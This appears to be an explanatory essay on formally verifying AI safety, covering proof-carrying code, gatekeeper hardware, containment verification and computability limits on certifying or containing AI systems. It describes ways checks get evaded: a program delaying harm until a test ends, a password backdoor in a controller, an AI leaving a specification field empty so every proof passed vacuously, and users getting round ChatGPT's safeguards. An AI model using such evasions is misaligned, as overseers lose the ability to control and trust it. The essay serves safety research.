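Control engineers call an expression like this a barrier function. Finding this one took a little algebra, but nobody may be able to write one by hand for a network of forty pumps and a dozen tanks. In *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann, who directs a British research programme on mathematical guarantees for AI, proposes training neural networks to find such expressions. A small, separate program could check each expression, so nobody would have to trust the neural network that found it.

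Tegmark and Omohundro's whole programme relies on proofs being harder to find than to check. A proof is a string of symbols, so the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length, but a checker only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier ones. The checker for Metamath, a language for formal proofs, is 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof. Splitting a proof into parts makes the search much easier. If a proof requires 100 yes-or-no choices, there are about 10³⁰ combinations to try. If it can be split into two halves of 50 choices each and these are searched separately, there are about 2 × 10¹⁵ in total.

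When Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023, people still had to do most of the work of finding proofs, and verifying even a small operating system took enormous effort. AI systems have since taken over much of that work. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), an account by a formal-methods specialist who works with a fleet of AI systems, concludes that machine verification now saves more work than it requires. It mentions an AI-written collection of formal economics that is 986,000 lines long. This is one expert's experience, and others' may differ, but the shift toward AI doing this work is clear enough.

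Writing the specification has not become easier at the same pace. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that when AI systems translate plain-language requirements into formal ones, the results are usually well formed but often differ in meaning from the originals. A proof of the wrong statement gives false assurance, so an engineer who asks for "safe pressure" and gets a correct proof about the average pressure over an hour is worse off than one who gets an error message.

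### Programs and machines that demand proofs

Because checking a proof is easy, whoever supplies a program can be required to find the proof. In a 1998 thesis, the computer scientist George Necula developed proof-carrying code, software that comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a stated specification. The receiving computer checks the proof and refuses the program if the check fails. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the program or why. Suppose the town's AI system designs a new governor that saves electricity. The pump would accept it only with a proof that, in the engineers' model, the pressure still never exceeds six bar.

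Necula's early work applied the method to modest properties, such as whether a program uses its data types correctly. Tegmark and Omohundro want to apply it to everything a powerful AI system runs. AI systems would discover the algorithms, write the code and prove it correct. People would keep control of the specification, with AI help, and no AI system would write the checker. Tegmark calls this division of labour "vericoding" in his talk *Provably Safe AI*.

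Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect the verified programs to be neural networks, which look too messy inside to verify. They argue that networks are much better than other software at learning but have no special advantage in carrying out what they have learned, so ordinary code could do the same job once the learning is done. An AI system might write out its own knowledge as code, but they worry that this would take a system as capable as the ones people are trying to control, in which case the method could arrive too late. They also suggest that a second AI system could examine the trained network, extract the algorithm and rewrite it. This is plausible for a pump controller, whose code might fit on a few pages, but it would be much harder for a system that can read any engineering textbook and write a million characters about pumps.

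Proof-carrying code protects only machines that require a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore build provably compliant hardware, in which a secure chip enforces a "provable contract", a formal set of conditions that the chip checks before it allows a physical action. A condition might be a valid cryptographic signature or a proof about a program. Meta-contracts would control changes to the contracts. The town could seal such a chip into the motor and require two signatures from the water board before anyone could raise the six-bar limit.

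The chip would erase its keys if its sensors detected tampering, so a thief would gain nothing by breaking it open. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that an attacker could abuse this defence to disable equipment. For example, a vandal could cut off the town's water by drilling into the chip.

Their most ambitious example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make the DNA and releases the virus from drones. In their scheme, the chips that run the AI system, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each refuse to operate without a proof of safety. The attack would fail if any one of these checks worked. The example also shows how much a proof of safety can require, because the synthesiser would need a formal statement of what makes a DNA sequence safe for people.

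### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues made the world model an explicit part of the guarantee, alongside the specification and the verifier, because without one, engineers can verify only how a program's outputs depend on its inputs. For example, they can prove from the code alone that the governor never allows a rise larger than six minus the gauge reading. To prove a claim about an outcome, such as that the main never exceeds six bar, they also need equations for how the motor affects the water.

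Under the framework, the verifier can provide a proof, a firm limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit that improves as the verifier does more computing. Dalrymple and colleagues would have society decide the acceptable level of risk, ideally through collective deliberation. For instance, the townspeople might decide that one burst main in a hundred years is tolerable.

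Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot give this kind of assurance. OpenAI and outside testers spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without a failure probably fails less than once in a million miles, but only while driving conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they get used to the car. They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, whereas better theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. That history is good evidence for modelling but weaker evidence for formal proof, since bridge engineers achieved most of the improvement with approximate models and generous safety margins.

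ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, has paid for work on this approach since 2024. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* predicted that people would eventually build human-auditable models of all the physical and social conditions that human flourishing depends on. The agency hoped demonstrations would help convince governments to let powerful AI systems act only through verified gatekeepers.

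The programme's near-term aims are now narrower. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple, then the director, discussed the decision to cancel the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems. General-purpose systems were improving so fast that Dalrymple expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. The programme moved the £18 million set aside for that training into tools for writing, storing and checking proofs. In May 2026 Dalrymple's successor, Ammann, wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme, which ends in late 2027, is starting with cybersecurity. Ammann hopes to go on to physical systems, with water operations among the candidates.

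Dalrymple's favoured demonstration was a verified firewall for the public internet links that power grids and water systems now use. A firewall suits the method well because it handles messages, which a computer can represent exactly. It could stop an intruder from sending commands to the town's pump. It couldn't ensure that commands from the town's own AI system are wise, because that depends on pipes and people, which a firewall's specification doesn't cover.

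### Containment verification

Moon and Varshney also stay on the software side of that line, and their proof covers every possible AI system. They wrote their model of the PocketFlow framework in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. In their program, the AI system is a procedure with no body that returns a value of the type "Action". The program specifies nothing else about it, so the proof has to work for any action at any moment. This plays the same role as *uₜ* in the pump proof.

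The type is a closed list of the forms that a request can take, and PocketFlow's list has four. An AI system can't express any other request in a form that the framework accepts, so no filter has to recognise such a request as dangerous.

The harder part is to connect a simple description, in which safety is easy to prove, to the more complicated program that runs. Moon and Varshney do this by refinement. They describe both the abstract version and the implementation as state machines, in which each action leads to a new state and an event at the effect boundary, such as reading a file. They then set up a matching between the two machines' states and between their events, and prove that:

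- the starting states match;
- from matched states, whenever the implementation takes a step, the abstract version can take one with the same action, a matching event and a matching new state;
- if the abstract step obeys the safety policy, so does the implementation's step.

The soundness theorem follows by induction. Suppose the abstract version obeys the policy for every sequence of actions. Any run of the implementation starts in a matched state, and each of its steps has an abstract counterpart that obeys the policy, so each step of the run obeys it too. Because this holds for any run, it holds for any AI system, whatever its training or aims.

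Refinement can catch mistakes that look trivial. The pump's abstract governor works with exact numbers, but a chip might store the pressure in hundredths of a bar. If the chip rounds down, it stores 5.539 bar as 5.53, allows a rise of 0.47 and lets the pressure reach 6.009. Trying to prove that the chip matches the abstract governor would fail at that step. If the chip rounds up instead, it never allows a larger rise than the abstract governor would, and the proof succeeds.

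AI systems wrote most of the specifications and proofs for two small agents, one that reads files and one that looks up documents before it answers. Dafny checked each path through the program in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds, then translated the verified code into Python. In tests that mixed allowed and forbidden requests, the Python program let only the allowed ones through.

Moon and Varshney hid the code from an AI system while it wrote the safety property, so that the property wouldn't merely restate what the code already did. They also damaged each proof on purpose and checked that Dafny rejected the damaged versions. These precautions had a gap, which appeared in a comparison run where the AI system could see the code and the code didn't fit the standard template. The system left one field of the template empty, so the safety property for that field was automatically true because it applied to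 nothing, and every check passed. In the same way, a pump whose log is always empty satisfies the rule that every logged pressure is at most six bar.

Moon and Varshney name three ways in which a verified framework could still fail. The proof could fail, an effect could bypass the interface, or the policy could leave out something that people wanted. Dafny would report only the first, so the written policy, the translation tools and the claim that nothing bypasses the interface remain in the trusted base. Moon and Varshney argue that these are ordinary engineering matters that don't get harder as AI systems become more capable. That is true of the theorem, but a more capable system is also better at finding a flaw in the underlying operating system, which is one reason they recommend also running the framework inside a sandbox.

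The guarantee also gets weaker as the interface allows more. If one of the allowed actions is "run any command on this computer", the theorem is still true but rules out almost nothing.

Truthfulness and manipulation fall outside the method because a policy can refer only to an action's type and contents, the resulting event and the state of the framework. The town's policy could require the report to be under a megabyte and to give the pipe's rating as a number between one and twenty, but it could not require the number to be right, because that depends on the pipe, which is not part of the framework's state. The town could add the manufacturer's figures to the state and require the report to agree with them, but someone would have to do this for every fact that matters, and the figures could be wrong. Manipulation is even harder to rule out, because whether a true sentence misleads an engineer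 depends on what the engineer already believes.

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found that checking actions as they happen is the most mature branch of the field and the only one with demonstrated use in production. The guarantees from these checks cover only one or a few steps ahead. In one surveyed study of AI agents that carry out transactions for customers, blocking most unsafe actions did not reliably result in the agents completing their tasks safely.

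### Must an unproved system be breakable?

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that there is no safe alternative to proof. They start from Gödel's 1929 completeness theorem. Since even the largest computer has a finite number of states, they reason, there must be some way to violate any safety property that has no proof, and a powerful enough AI system may well find it.

The theorem applies to first-order logic, the standard language for formal mathematics. If a statement is true in every structure that satisfies a set of axioms, it can be proved from those axioms. So if it can't be proved, it is false in at least one such structure, but that structure need not be the machine in the pump house. If the engineers' axioms leave out how fast the valves can close, the engineers can't prove that the pressure stays below six bar, because a valve slams shut in some waterworks that fit the axioms, whether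 or not one could in the town's.

The argument does work for a finite machine that the axioms describe completely. Such a machine can reach only so many states, and either one of them violates the specification or none does. A list of all the reachable states, with a check of each, would be a proof. (This doesn't even need Gödel's theorem. For programs with unlimited memory, by contrast, the same kind of question can be undecidable.)

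The list of states can be too long to check. A governor with a single kilobyte of memory has up to 2⁸¹⁹² states, a number with 2,467 digits. The induction proof for the pump avoids the list by covering every pressure with one line of algebra, but such a shortcut is not guaranteed to exist. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) proves a related limit for programs judged only on their first *T* steps. A checker can always reach the right answer about these programs, but for some of them, any checker that is never wrong has to do about as much work as running the program for all *T* steps. Checking a guarantee that covers a year of running such a program could take about a year, even for a single input.

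A machine can be unbreakable even if no one knows a proof of it. Suppose a programmer adds a back door to the governor that drops the pressure limit when it receives a 256-bit password. The program checks each input by scrambling it with a cryptographic function and comparing the result with a stored number, so the password itself isn't in the program. If the programmer chose that number at random and the function behaves like a random one, there is about a 37% chance that no password works and the governor is safe. In that case, a proof exists, but the obvious one requires trying all 2²⁵⁶ passwords, which would take more than 10⁵¹ years at a billion billion a second.

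The same example shows that a breakable machine may be safe in practice, because a violation that exists in principle is dangerous only if someone can find it. If a password does exist, an attacker must do the same search to find it, unless someone discovers a weakness in the scrambling function.

The town doesn't need the completeness argument to justify demanding proofs. It would reject any program that arrives without a proof, including the governor with the back door. Omohundro has made the same point to people who cite the limits of program verification. He says engineers don't have to verify arbitrary programs, because they can design systems that can be verified. This rule will exclude some safe programs, which matters little for a pump governor but a great deal for anything that only a large neural network can do.

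### Proofs about the physical world

In an earlier talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said that by "provable" he means the laws of physics make the harm impossible. Some people who use formal methods every day think this promises far too much. One of them is Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained Hypothesis, a software-testing tool used by about a million developers.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches the world closely enough, and would rather spend the effort asking directly what could go wrong and why. One proposal is that DNA synthesisers should demand a proof that each sequence is safe. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that the biology needed for this is something like a thousand years away. Biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

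Existing uses of verification support the narrower view. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, NASA's engineers formally checked its landing software for certain internal faults. They had no proof that the rover would land. Most of what can go wrong on a Mars mission is not a software bug, so such a proof would also have had to cover the parachute, the dust and every transistor on board.

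Omohundro replies that a proof only has to calculate a range that certainly contains the true value, without predicting what a physical system will do. The engineers don't need to follow every eddy in the water main if they can show that the motor never supplies enough energy to push the pressure past six bar. The accuracy required depends on how strong an adversary the system has to withstand. Omohundro also argues that the physics of everyday matter is already known and that engineers have reliable rules for applying it. People cross old bridges without worrying, and a proof checker could confirm that a new design follows the same rules.

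Enclosures can become too wide to be useful. If the engineers know only that a pressure lies between four and five bar, the simplest method calculates that the pressure minus itself lies between minus one and one bar, because it treats the two identical quantities as unrelated. These overestimates accumulate in a long calculation. For example, an uncertainty of a thousandth of a bar that doubles at every step exceeds eight bar after 13 steps. Better methods track how quantities depend on each other, but they need more computing. They work well for a pipe but badly for a neural network with billions of weights, which Hatfield-Dodds considers far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle.

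Omohundro would leave neural networks unverified and require them to produce a simpler program or plan that comes with a proof. Hatfield-Dodds approves of using AI to write verified software but doubts that it can replace work on the safety of AI itself. Ordinary programs will not match machine learning at the tasks it does best, so people will keep using unverified systems for those tasks. Anyone can also turn a tool that gives advice into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and passing its answers to a robot.

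A proof must also describe the machine that is actually installed. A proof that the motor's chip refuses unsafe programs is worth little if the chip in the pump house has a manufacturing fault or a secret extra circuit. Anyone can check the mathematics from a file, but ruling out these defects requires inspecting the chip itself. Ammann lists this problem among the programme's open problems. Omohundro accepts a related point about adversaries, that an engineer's rules for steel beams stop being reliable if an attacker can tamper with the steel.

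Omohundro has the better case about the pump. Pressure in pipes follows equations that engineers have trusted for more than a century, the equipment is small enough to inspect, and the town can allow for the remaining uncertainty by using a thicker pipe. Hatfield-Dodds is right about the DNA proposal as Tegmark and Omohundro first stated it. A synthesiser that refuses to make a fixed list of known pathogens is much more realistic, but a proof that it won't make those pathogens doesn't show that what it does make is harmless.

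In *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024) proposed a mechanical lock, with a proof that nobody can pick it, as an intermediate test case. One commenter, who had worked on provable security in cryptography, was sceptical of the wider plan because cryptographers had needed decades to define much simpler ideas precisely. The lock raises the same difficulty on a small scale, since its designers must first define exactly what counts as picking it.

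Hatfield-Dodds called the lock "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet against it. Goldhaber accepted, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. Hatfield-Dodds wins unless there are both a verified design and at least three working copies by the end of 2026. If the copies exist, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick one of the locks.

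## What computability theory says about certifying programs

If every new governor must come with a proof, whoever supplies the program has to find one. The water board might prefer an automatic checker, but nobody can write one that reads the code of any proposed program and always determines correctly whether it can break the rules. This impossibility follows from a result that Alan Turing proved in 1936.

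### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs halt and others run forever. A program that counts up from one and stops at the first number above 100 will halt, but one that counts up from one and stops at the first negative number never will. The halting problem is the problem of determining, from a program's code and its input, whether it will halt.

Suppose a checker, *H*, always answers this question correctly. A programmer could then use *H* to write another program, *G*, which takes the code of any program and uses *H* to check whether that program halts when its input is its own code. If *H* outputs "halts", *G* loops forever, and if *H* outputs "runs forever", *G* stops. When *G* runs on its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what *H* outputs about it. *H* is wrong in either case, so no such checker exists. A yes-or-no question like this, which no program can answer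 correctly in every case, is called undecidable.

Anyone can confirm that a program halts by running it until it does. But no procedure can confirm, for every program that runs forever, that it does so. If one existed, a checker could run it alongside the program and always find out whether the program halts.

Turing's proof rules out a single method that works for every program, but people can still settle individual cases. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate this with busy beavers. Of all the simple machines with *n* internal states that eventually halt, the busy beaver writes the most symbols on a blank tape. The five-state busy beaver writes 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps. When they wrote, about 40 other five-state machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. The best six-state machine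 Alfonseca and colleagues knew of runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps. As *n* grows, the methods needed to settle each case must become more complicated without limit.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to almost every question about what programs do. A property is semantic if it depends only on a program's behaviour, not on how someone wrote it. For example, "the program outputs a seven for some input" is semantic, whereas "the code contains a loop" is a fact about the text that a simple program can check. Rice's theorem states that every semantic property that some programs have and others lack is undecidable.

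*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) sets out the full proof, which turns any checker for such a property into a checker for halting. One such property is outputting a seven. A program that never outputs anything lacks it, and some program *q* has it. To find out whether a program *x* halts on an input *w*, one can write a new program that runs *x* on *w*, discarding any output, and then does whatever *q* does. If *x* halts, the new program outputs a seven, as *q* does, but if *x* runs forever, the new program never outputs anything. A checker for this property would therefore solve the halting problem. If a program that never outputs anything has the property, the same argument works with a *q* that lacks it.

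### Running a computation, then doing harm

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this reasoning to harm. For any program *T* and input *I*, they define a program that runs *T* on *I* in isolation, so that the run itself affects nobody, and then carries out an operation that harms people. In the town's case, this could be running the motor at full speed with the outlet shut. The combined program does harm if and only if *T* halts on *I*. A checker that could always determine whether a program will harm people would therefore solve the halting problem, so the question is undecidable.

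"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" extends this to superintelligence by further assuming that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program on any input, that it takes the state of the world as its input, and that its language includes at least one explicit operation that harms people and finishes in a finite time. The paper calls a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. It concludes that no algorithm can do this in every case, and hence that superintelligence cannot be contained.

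The fact that no checker works for every program doesn't mean that a particular machine cannot be contained, but others have accepted that conclusion. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, for example, cites the proof as one of several reasons to stop pursuing perfect control.

The town has to contain only one machine rather than every possible program. Even if its AI system can simulate any computation, the induction proof holds as long as the system can control the motor only through the governor. The proof covers every sequence of commands, so the engineers don't have to predict which ones the system will send, which they can't do.

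The definition of containment also requires the control strategy to allow every harmless action, so a strategy that blocks everything is safe but fails the definition. Alfonseca and colleagues write that even the best case leaves an arbitrarily small but positive error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful. However, a cautious checker can limit its errors to refusing some harmless programs, and never admit a harmful one.

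Finally, if harm is an explicit operation, a control program can block it when it is about to run. Real harms are seldom so explicit. For example, a wrong pressure rating in a report looks like any other number. Such harms are hard to specify and recognise, and would remain so even if the halting problem were solvable.

These theorems limit what a certifier can guarantee, but they don't make an AI system any more capable or dangerous. The program in the proof could be a few lines long and have no intelligence, and a program that nobody can certify may still be harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues similarly note that nobody can prove that opening a smartphone app won't set off a chain of events that ends in a nuclear war, yet people are rightly confident that it won't. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. That doubt is sensible, but it rests on what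 such a system might be able to do, which computability theory doesn't cover.

### Admitting only programs built to be checked

Omohundro replied to arguments of this kind that engineers can choose to build only systems they can verify. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply and accept that formal verification works for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those for train scheduling. But they argue that a superintelligence cannot be so restricted, because people would want its help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. For that it would need powerful sensors, the state of the world as its input and a language that can express any computation.

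Programs written in a general language can still be easy to check, though this answer treats them all as uncheckable. Programmers write easily checked programs in such languages every day, and the town's governor could be one of those programs. The answer also assumes that the AI system must be checked, but in containment verification, engineers prove properties of the small framework around the system and leave the system as general as they like. The answer is stronger as a point about usefulness, because a system that can only send commands to a governor will not do much about an epidemic, and permitting more actions weakens the guarantee.

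Another reply is to admit only programs guaranteed to halt on finite machines. Gumbau Mezquita discusses a 2025 proposal of this kind by Melo and colleagues, and objects that it makes only individual cases decidable. Engineers can in principle check any one finite machine exhaustively, but Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can even list all the statements that hold in every finite structure. So no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware. This objection is weak for the town, which has one computer in the pump house and can repeat the check when it buys another. A much bigger problem is the number of states to check.

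### What a gatekeeper can confirm

Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper who may read a program's code and take as long as necessary, but who must back every verdict with finite evidence that a machine can check. Suppose the rule is that a program must never open the drain valve of the town's storage tank. If a program breaks this rule, the evidence is the number of steps it takes to open the valve, which anyone can check by running the program for that long. But a program that runs another program *x* on input *w* and then opens the valve complies exactly when *x* never halts on *w*, and no procedure can confirm this in every case where it is true. A gatekeeper can therefore eventually confirm every violation of a "never" rule, but no scheme of evidence covers every program that complies.

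For example, a program might test the even numbers from four upwards and open the valve if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and the conjecture was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote. Other researchers had found no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸. Pérez-Acle ran a program of this kind in tests of up to a million steps, and it never broke the rule. A proof of the conjecture would certify this program but leave others uncertified.

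For some rules, the gatekeeper cannot confirm every violation either. One such rule is that a program's published report must be the same whichever of two secret memos it received. If the two versions match so far, they may still differ later. If one is shorter, that may be a violation, or the program may still be writing the rest. A rule that the program must eventually answer every request has the same problem, since a request unanswered for a year might still be answered tomorrow.

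Pérez-Acle proves that evidence can confirm compliance with a rule about visible behaviour only if, for every compliant program, some finite record of its behaviour is enough to show that it complies. It therefore helps to phrase rules, where possible, as things the program visibly does. "Log the gauge reading before sending the first command" is such a rule, because once the program has complied, nothing it does later can change that. This helps with procedures, but most of the town's requirements for its pump are that certain things never happen.

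A gatekeeper can still certify particular programs as safe forever, as the induction proof does for the governor. But every sound set of rules fails to certify some safe programs, and Pérez-Acle shows how to build one. The program searches for evidence of its own safety under those rules and opens the valve if it finds any. If the rules certified the program, it would open the valve and the certificate would be false. Sound rules therefore never certify it, so the search never ends and the valve stays shut. Such a program needs to be only slightly longer than the checker that applies the rules. Pérez-Acle's programs for four simple checkers were each about 950 characters longer.

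### Time limits and checkable lists

A time limit of *T* steps makes all these rules decidable, but a checker that is never wrong must run for about *T* steps on some programs. Pérez-Acle proves this with another program, which runs the checker on its own code. It opens the valve if the verdict is "safe" and does nothing if the verdict is "unsafe", so any verdict that arrives in time for the program to act on it is wrong.

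Pérez-Acle wrote an opponent of this kind for each of eight checkers and tried time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the full time limit was always right about its opponent. The other seven were always wrong, including one that ran the program for half the limit, one that searched the code for the forbidden operation, and one that flipped a coin. So a check before the run that is always faster than a sandboxed run must sometimes make mistakes or decline to answer.

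Declining to answer can be perfectly acceptable. Let *P* be the set of programs that obey the rules and *O* the set that the gatekeeper has promised to admit. The gatekeeper needs only a set *A* with

*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*

and a procedure that always decides whether a program belongs to *A*. Such a list contains every program the gatekeeper must admit and none that it must refuse. If programs may be left waiting indefinitely, a procedure that eventually confirms each member of *A* is enough.

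The town could promise to admit any governor that is a plain table with one row for each gauge reading, provided no row allows the pressure to rise above six bar. A checker can go through the table row by row. It would turn away safe governors written in any other form, which the town can tolerate. The Linux operating system applies the same principle by accepting small extension programs into its core only if a built-in verifier can prove them safe. The approach fails only when the promise covers too many programs. If it covers every safe program, *O* equals *P*, and no suitable *A* exists for a "never" rule.

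Lists of admitted programs that are easy to check can leave out many safe programs. Pérez-Acle tried the crude rule of admitting only programs in which the forbidden operation doesn't appear. Among all three-state machines of a certain kind, this rule admitted 71.9% of the safe ones, and among five-state machines it admitted 47.3%.

### Random programs and hostile ones

The theorems are about worst cases, so Pérez-Acle also measured how often random programs perform the forbidden operation, using 2.2 million programs of 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% ever did, usually almost at once. An eight-step test missed none of the unsafe four-instruction programs but 30.2% of the unsafe 24-instruction ones. A 32-step test missed at most 0.2% of unsafe programs at any length, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

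For the rule about secret memos, the test still wrongly rejected up to 0.37% of the compliant programs no matter how long it ran. In the longest tests, every wrongly rejected program published the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so one report was always longer than the other when the test stopped.

A short test is thus nearly always right about whether a random program will perform the forbidden operation. But the percentages don't carry over to software that people or AI systems write, because that software isn't a random string of instructions. They are least informative about a program whose author gains by getting it past the check, since the author can find out how long the test lasts and delay the harmful step until just afterwards. A town can learn a lot from testing its governor if it trusts the supplier, but if it suspects the supplier, it needs a list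 it can check or a governor that blocks the command.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

A certificate applies to a particular program, but an AI system might change its own code. Gumbau Mezquita models this with a fixed procedure *Φ*, which takes a program's code and returns the code of its next version. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program and its next version are both safe or both unsafe, if three conditions hold. The first is that the next version's behaviour depends only on what the current version does, not on how it is written. The second is that a program that never answers counts as unsafe, and so does its next version. The third is that *Φ* turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.

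This is another case of Rice's theorem, because under these conditions "keeps its status" is a semantic property that some programs have and others lack. In the paper's example, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and *Φ* changes every program so that the changed program can answer only the input zero.

The theorem is narrower than it may sound. It treats silence as unsafe, which suits a rule about answering requests but not the six-bar rule, because a governor that does nothing never raises the pressure. It also covers programs that were already unsafe before the change. The water board would ask whether a controller known to be safe will stay safe after the change, which is easy to answer in the paper's example because the answer is always no.

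Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove a cleaner result, which they also checked with the proof assistant Lean. No gate can always reach a decision and accept a proposed update exactly when it improves on the current program. Suppose a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on a given input and 0 otherwise, and the current program scores 0. The proposed update runs the gate on itself, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. If the gate accepts the update, it has accepted a program that is no better, and if it rejects the update, it has rejected a real improvement. The same limit applies to gates that use random numbers and have a limited chance of error.

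If the gate instead scores each program on a fixed number of steps and has a finite list of proposals, it can test them all. But Moser and colleagues show that the guarantee then covers only this limited score. They construct a series of updates that each raise the limited score while the true score falls. Something similar could happen in the town if it judged each new controller by a one-day simulation, and each version saved a little more electricity but wore out the bearings a little faster.

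The impossibility result does not apply to a gate that may reject some good updates, as with Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) describes one that starts from settings known to be safe and accepts only changes too small to use up the safety margin. If the margin is *m* and behaviour changes by at most *L* for each unit of change in the settings, any change smaller than *m*/*L* is safe. Scrivens tested this on GPT-2, a small 2019 language model, by varying 147,456 of its settings. The gate accepted 35.2% of the safe changes and no unsafe ones, provided the estimate of *L* was correct. Such a gate allows gradual improvement but would reject a complete redesign.

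### Parts that are safe separately

The town may also want to certify components one at a time and then connect them. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) shows why that isn't enough. The paper describes a system by its set of capabilities and a list of rules, each of which turns one or more capabilities into a new one. A set of capabilities is safe if applying the rules repeatedly never produces a forbidden capability.

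Suppose one component of the town's software has the password for the governor's settings and another has a network connection to the governor. The forbidden capability, changing the six-bar limit, requires both. Each component is safe alone because it can't change the limit, but the two together can. Spera's proof uses this structure, with two capabilities and one rule that needs both.

Undecidability plays no part here, because a program with a complete list of the rules can check the combined system in time proportional to the length of the list. The hard part is knowing all the rules. Engineers can also prove that each part is safe under stated assumptions about the others, for example that nothing holding the password is ever connected to the governor. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have for decades studied attacks that combine permissions. Spera found that 42.6% of 900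 recorded runs of AI systems using several tools included steps that needed several capabilities at once. Most such steps are presumably harmless, but they show that separate checks would often miss what a combination can do. Spera works for a company, Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the paper's methods, so there is a commercial interest in the remedy it proposes.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

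No simple checker can judge every program, and very capable AI systems have limits as judges too. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. They call a system accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it has at least some chance of answering any question to which a person has a provably correct answer.

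The proof uses a new program that takes two inputs, the code of a program *P* and a record of the AI system's reasoning about *P*. If the record is genuine and concludes that *P* always halts, the new program runs *P* on the same two inputs and returns a different output from *P*'s. Otherwise it stops at once. If the AI system is accurate, the new program always halts, because it runs *P* only when *P* always halts.

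But the system can never confirm this. If it did, someone could give the program its own code and the record of that conclusion. The program would then have to return an output different from its own, which is impossible. So an accurate system must answer "don't know", even though anyone who trusts the system can prove in a few lines that the program halts. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to checking whether a program ever enters a harmful state, as long as the AI system itself always halts and never enters such a state.

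The theorem is correct, but its definition of human-level reasoning is extremely demanding. A system fails if it misses a single question, even one constructed around that system. People would fail a similar test, since nobody can truthfully answer yes to "Will you answer no to this question?" The human proof also depends on trusting that the AI system is accurate. If it isn't, the program may run forever and the proof is worthless. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that people reason better in general, and they note that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. An accurate checker that sometimes answers "don't know" is good enough for the town. The town can refuse any governor that contains a copy of the checker, since controlling a pump doesn't require one.

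## Why a valid proof can fail to protect the real system

Suppose the town's checker accepts a new governor with a correct proof that the pressure never exceeds six bar in the engineers' model. The main can still burst if the model is wrong about the waterworks, so the town's protection depends on how likely such an error is and how much harm it would cause.

### When an argument rules out a disaster

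Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, analysed this problem for scientific reports on catastrophes, such as the risk that a particle accelerator destroys the Earth. Such a report gives the probability of the catastrophe on the condition that the report's own argument is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. The overall probability is then

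*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) *P*(not *A*).

An argument that *X* is impossible sets *P*(*X* | *A*) to zero, where *A* means that the argument is correct. The remaining probability of *X* is *P*(*X* | not *A*) *P*(not *A*). The argument cannot reduce this product, because it covers the cases where the argument is wrong.

Suppose the town's proof has a one-in-a-thousand chance of resting on a false assumption, and if it does, the main has a one-in-a-thousand chance of bursting. The risk of a burst is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. Ord and colleagues apply the same two guesses to a report that estimates a risk at one in a billion, and they also get about one in a million. With that chance of a flaw, proving an event impossible is hardly better than showing that its probability is one in a billion.

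A one-in-a-million risk of a water main failing is easy to accept, but the same risk of a disaster that would kill a billion people amounts to a thousand expected deaths.

The guess about harm also assumes that nobody is looking for the flaw. If the controller gains from exceeding six bar and is good at finding states that the model describes wrongly, *P*(*X* | not *A*) approaches 1, and the remaining risk approaches one in a thousand. Tegmark and Omohundro are right that no amount of intelligence can achieve what is provably impossible, but this concerns *P*(*X* | *A*), and intelligence can still raise *P*(*X* | not *A*).

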